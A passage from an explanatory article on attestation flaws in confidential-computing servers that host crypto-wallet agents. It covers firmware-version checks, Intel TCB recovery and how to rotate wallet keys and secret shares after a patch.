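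Phala did change the code for several other findings. Its quote-checking library had not used Intel's lists of cancelled certificates, so it could have accepted a quote signed with a stolen key that Intel had already cancelled. The auditors also found that an operator could name a program by a label such as "latest", which let whoever controlled the download site replace the program without changing the settings hash. Phala agreed to tell operators to name each program by its own hash.

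### Making a dishonest host install the patch

A host who wants to steal from an agent has no reason to install a patch, so the agent's depositors have to check the firmware version in the quote as well as the code hash. The Fabricked forgery replaced the hash, but Schlüter and colleagues do not describe changing the firmware version. A check against AMD's minimum versions should therefore reject an unpatched server.

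Intel rates machines for its customers and can lower the rating of those with old versions through a process called TCB recovery. The recovery can come well after Intel releases a patch. For a flaw in Xeon 6 processors that it disclosed on August 11, Intel (2026) had released the fix but was still planning the recovery. Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* lists consecutive recoveries with the August 2025 and February 2026 updates. An unpatched server may keep a good rating until the next recovery, so depositors should set their own minimum versions.

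### Replacing keys after a patch

Patching a server does not show whether keys were stolen from it before the patch. ETH Zurich reported Fabricked to AMD in August 2025, and the first fix came out in November. Someone else could have found the flaw earlier, and a host who used it would have left no sign detectable from inside the virtual machine. An operator should therefore treat any key used on a vulnerable server as possibly stolen if the host had both the access and a reason to steal it. The risk is small for an agent on a large cloud service that patched its servers before the disclosure, but much greater if the agent's own operator or an unknown company runs the server.

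The host should install the patch and restart the server first, because a new key created before the patch would be just as exposed as the old one. The operator or depositors should then get a new quote and check both the code and the firmware version. The agent should create a new key and send its money to the new address only after these checks. Until the patch is ready, an ordinary owner can move the money to a hardware wallet.

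A Dstack agent may keep its old key when it restarts after a patch, because the key service is designed to return the same secrets to later versions so that an agent keeps its wallet through an update. To replace the key, the operator has to set up a new instance or change the key in some other way. If the key service itself ran on a vulnerable server, its master secret may need replacing too, because a thief who had copied it could calculate the new keys.

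After the owner moves the money, customers may keep paying the old address, and a contract may still accept the old key's signature. The owner therefore has to give customers the new address and remove the old key from every contract that accepts it. Any API keys and account passwords that were in the enclave's memory also need replacing.

A split key can be easier to repair, because the holders can create new shares without changing the wallet's address. In the earlier example, the key was 7 and the line rose by 3 at each step, giving shares of 10, 13 and 16. The holders can keep the starting height of 7 but change the slope to 5, which gives 12, 17 and 22. A thief who stole the old second share, 13, and later steals the new first share, 12, would draw a line that starts at 11 and get the wrong key. This works only if the holders delete the old shares and the thief had stolen fewer of them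 than a signature needs, because two old shares still reveal the key.

Agents that exclude their operators are the hardest to repair, since nobody else can move their money. Before they give up access, the makers have to give the agent's program a way to create a new key and transfer everything to it. Otherwise, the agent must either keep using a key that may have been stolen or depend on somebody who can approve new code.
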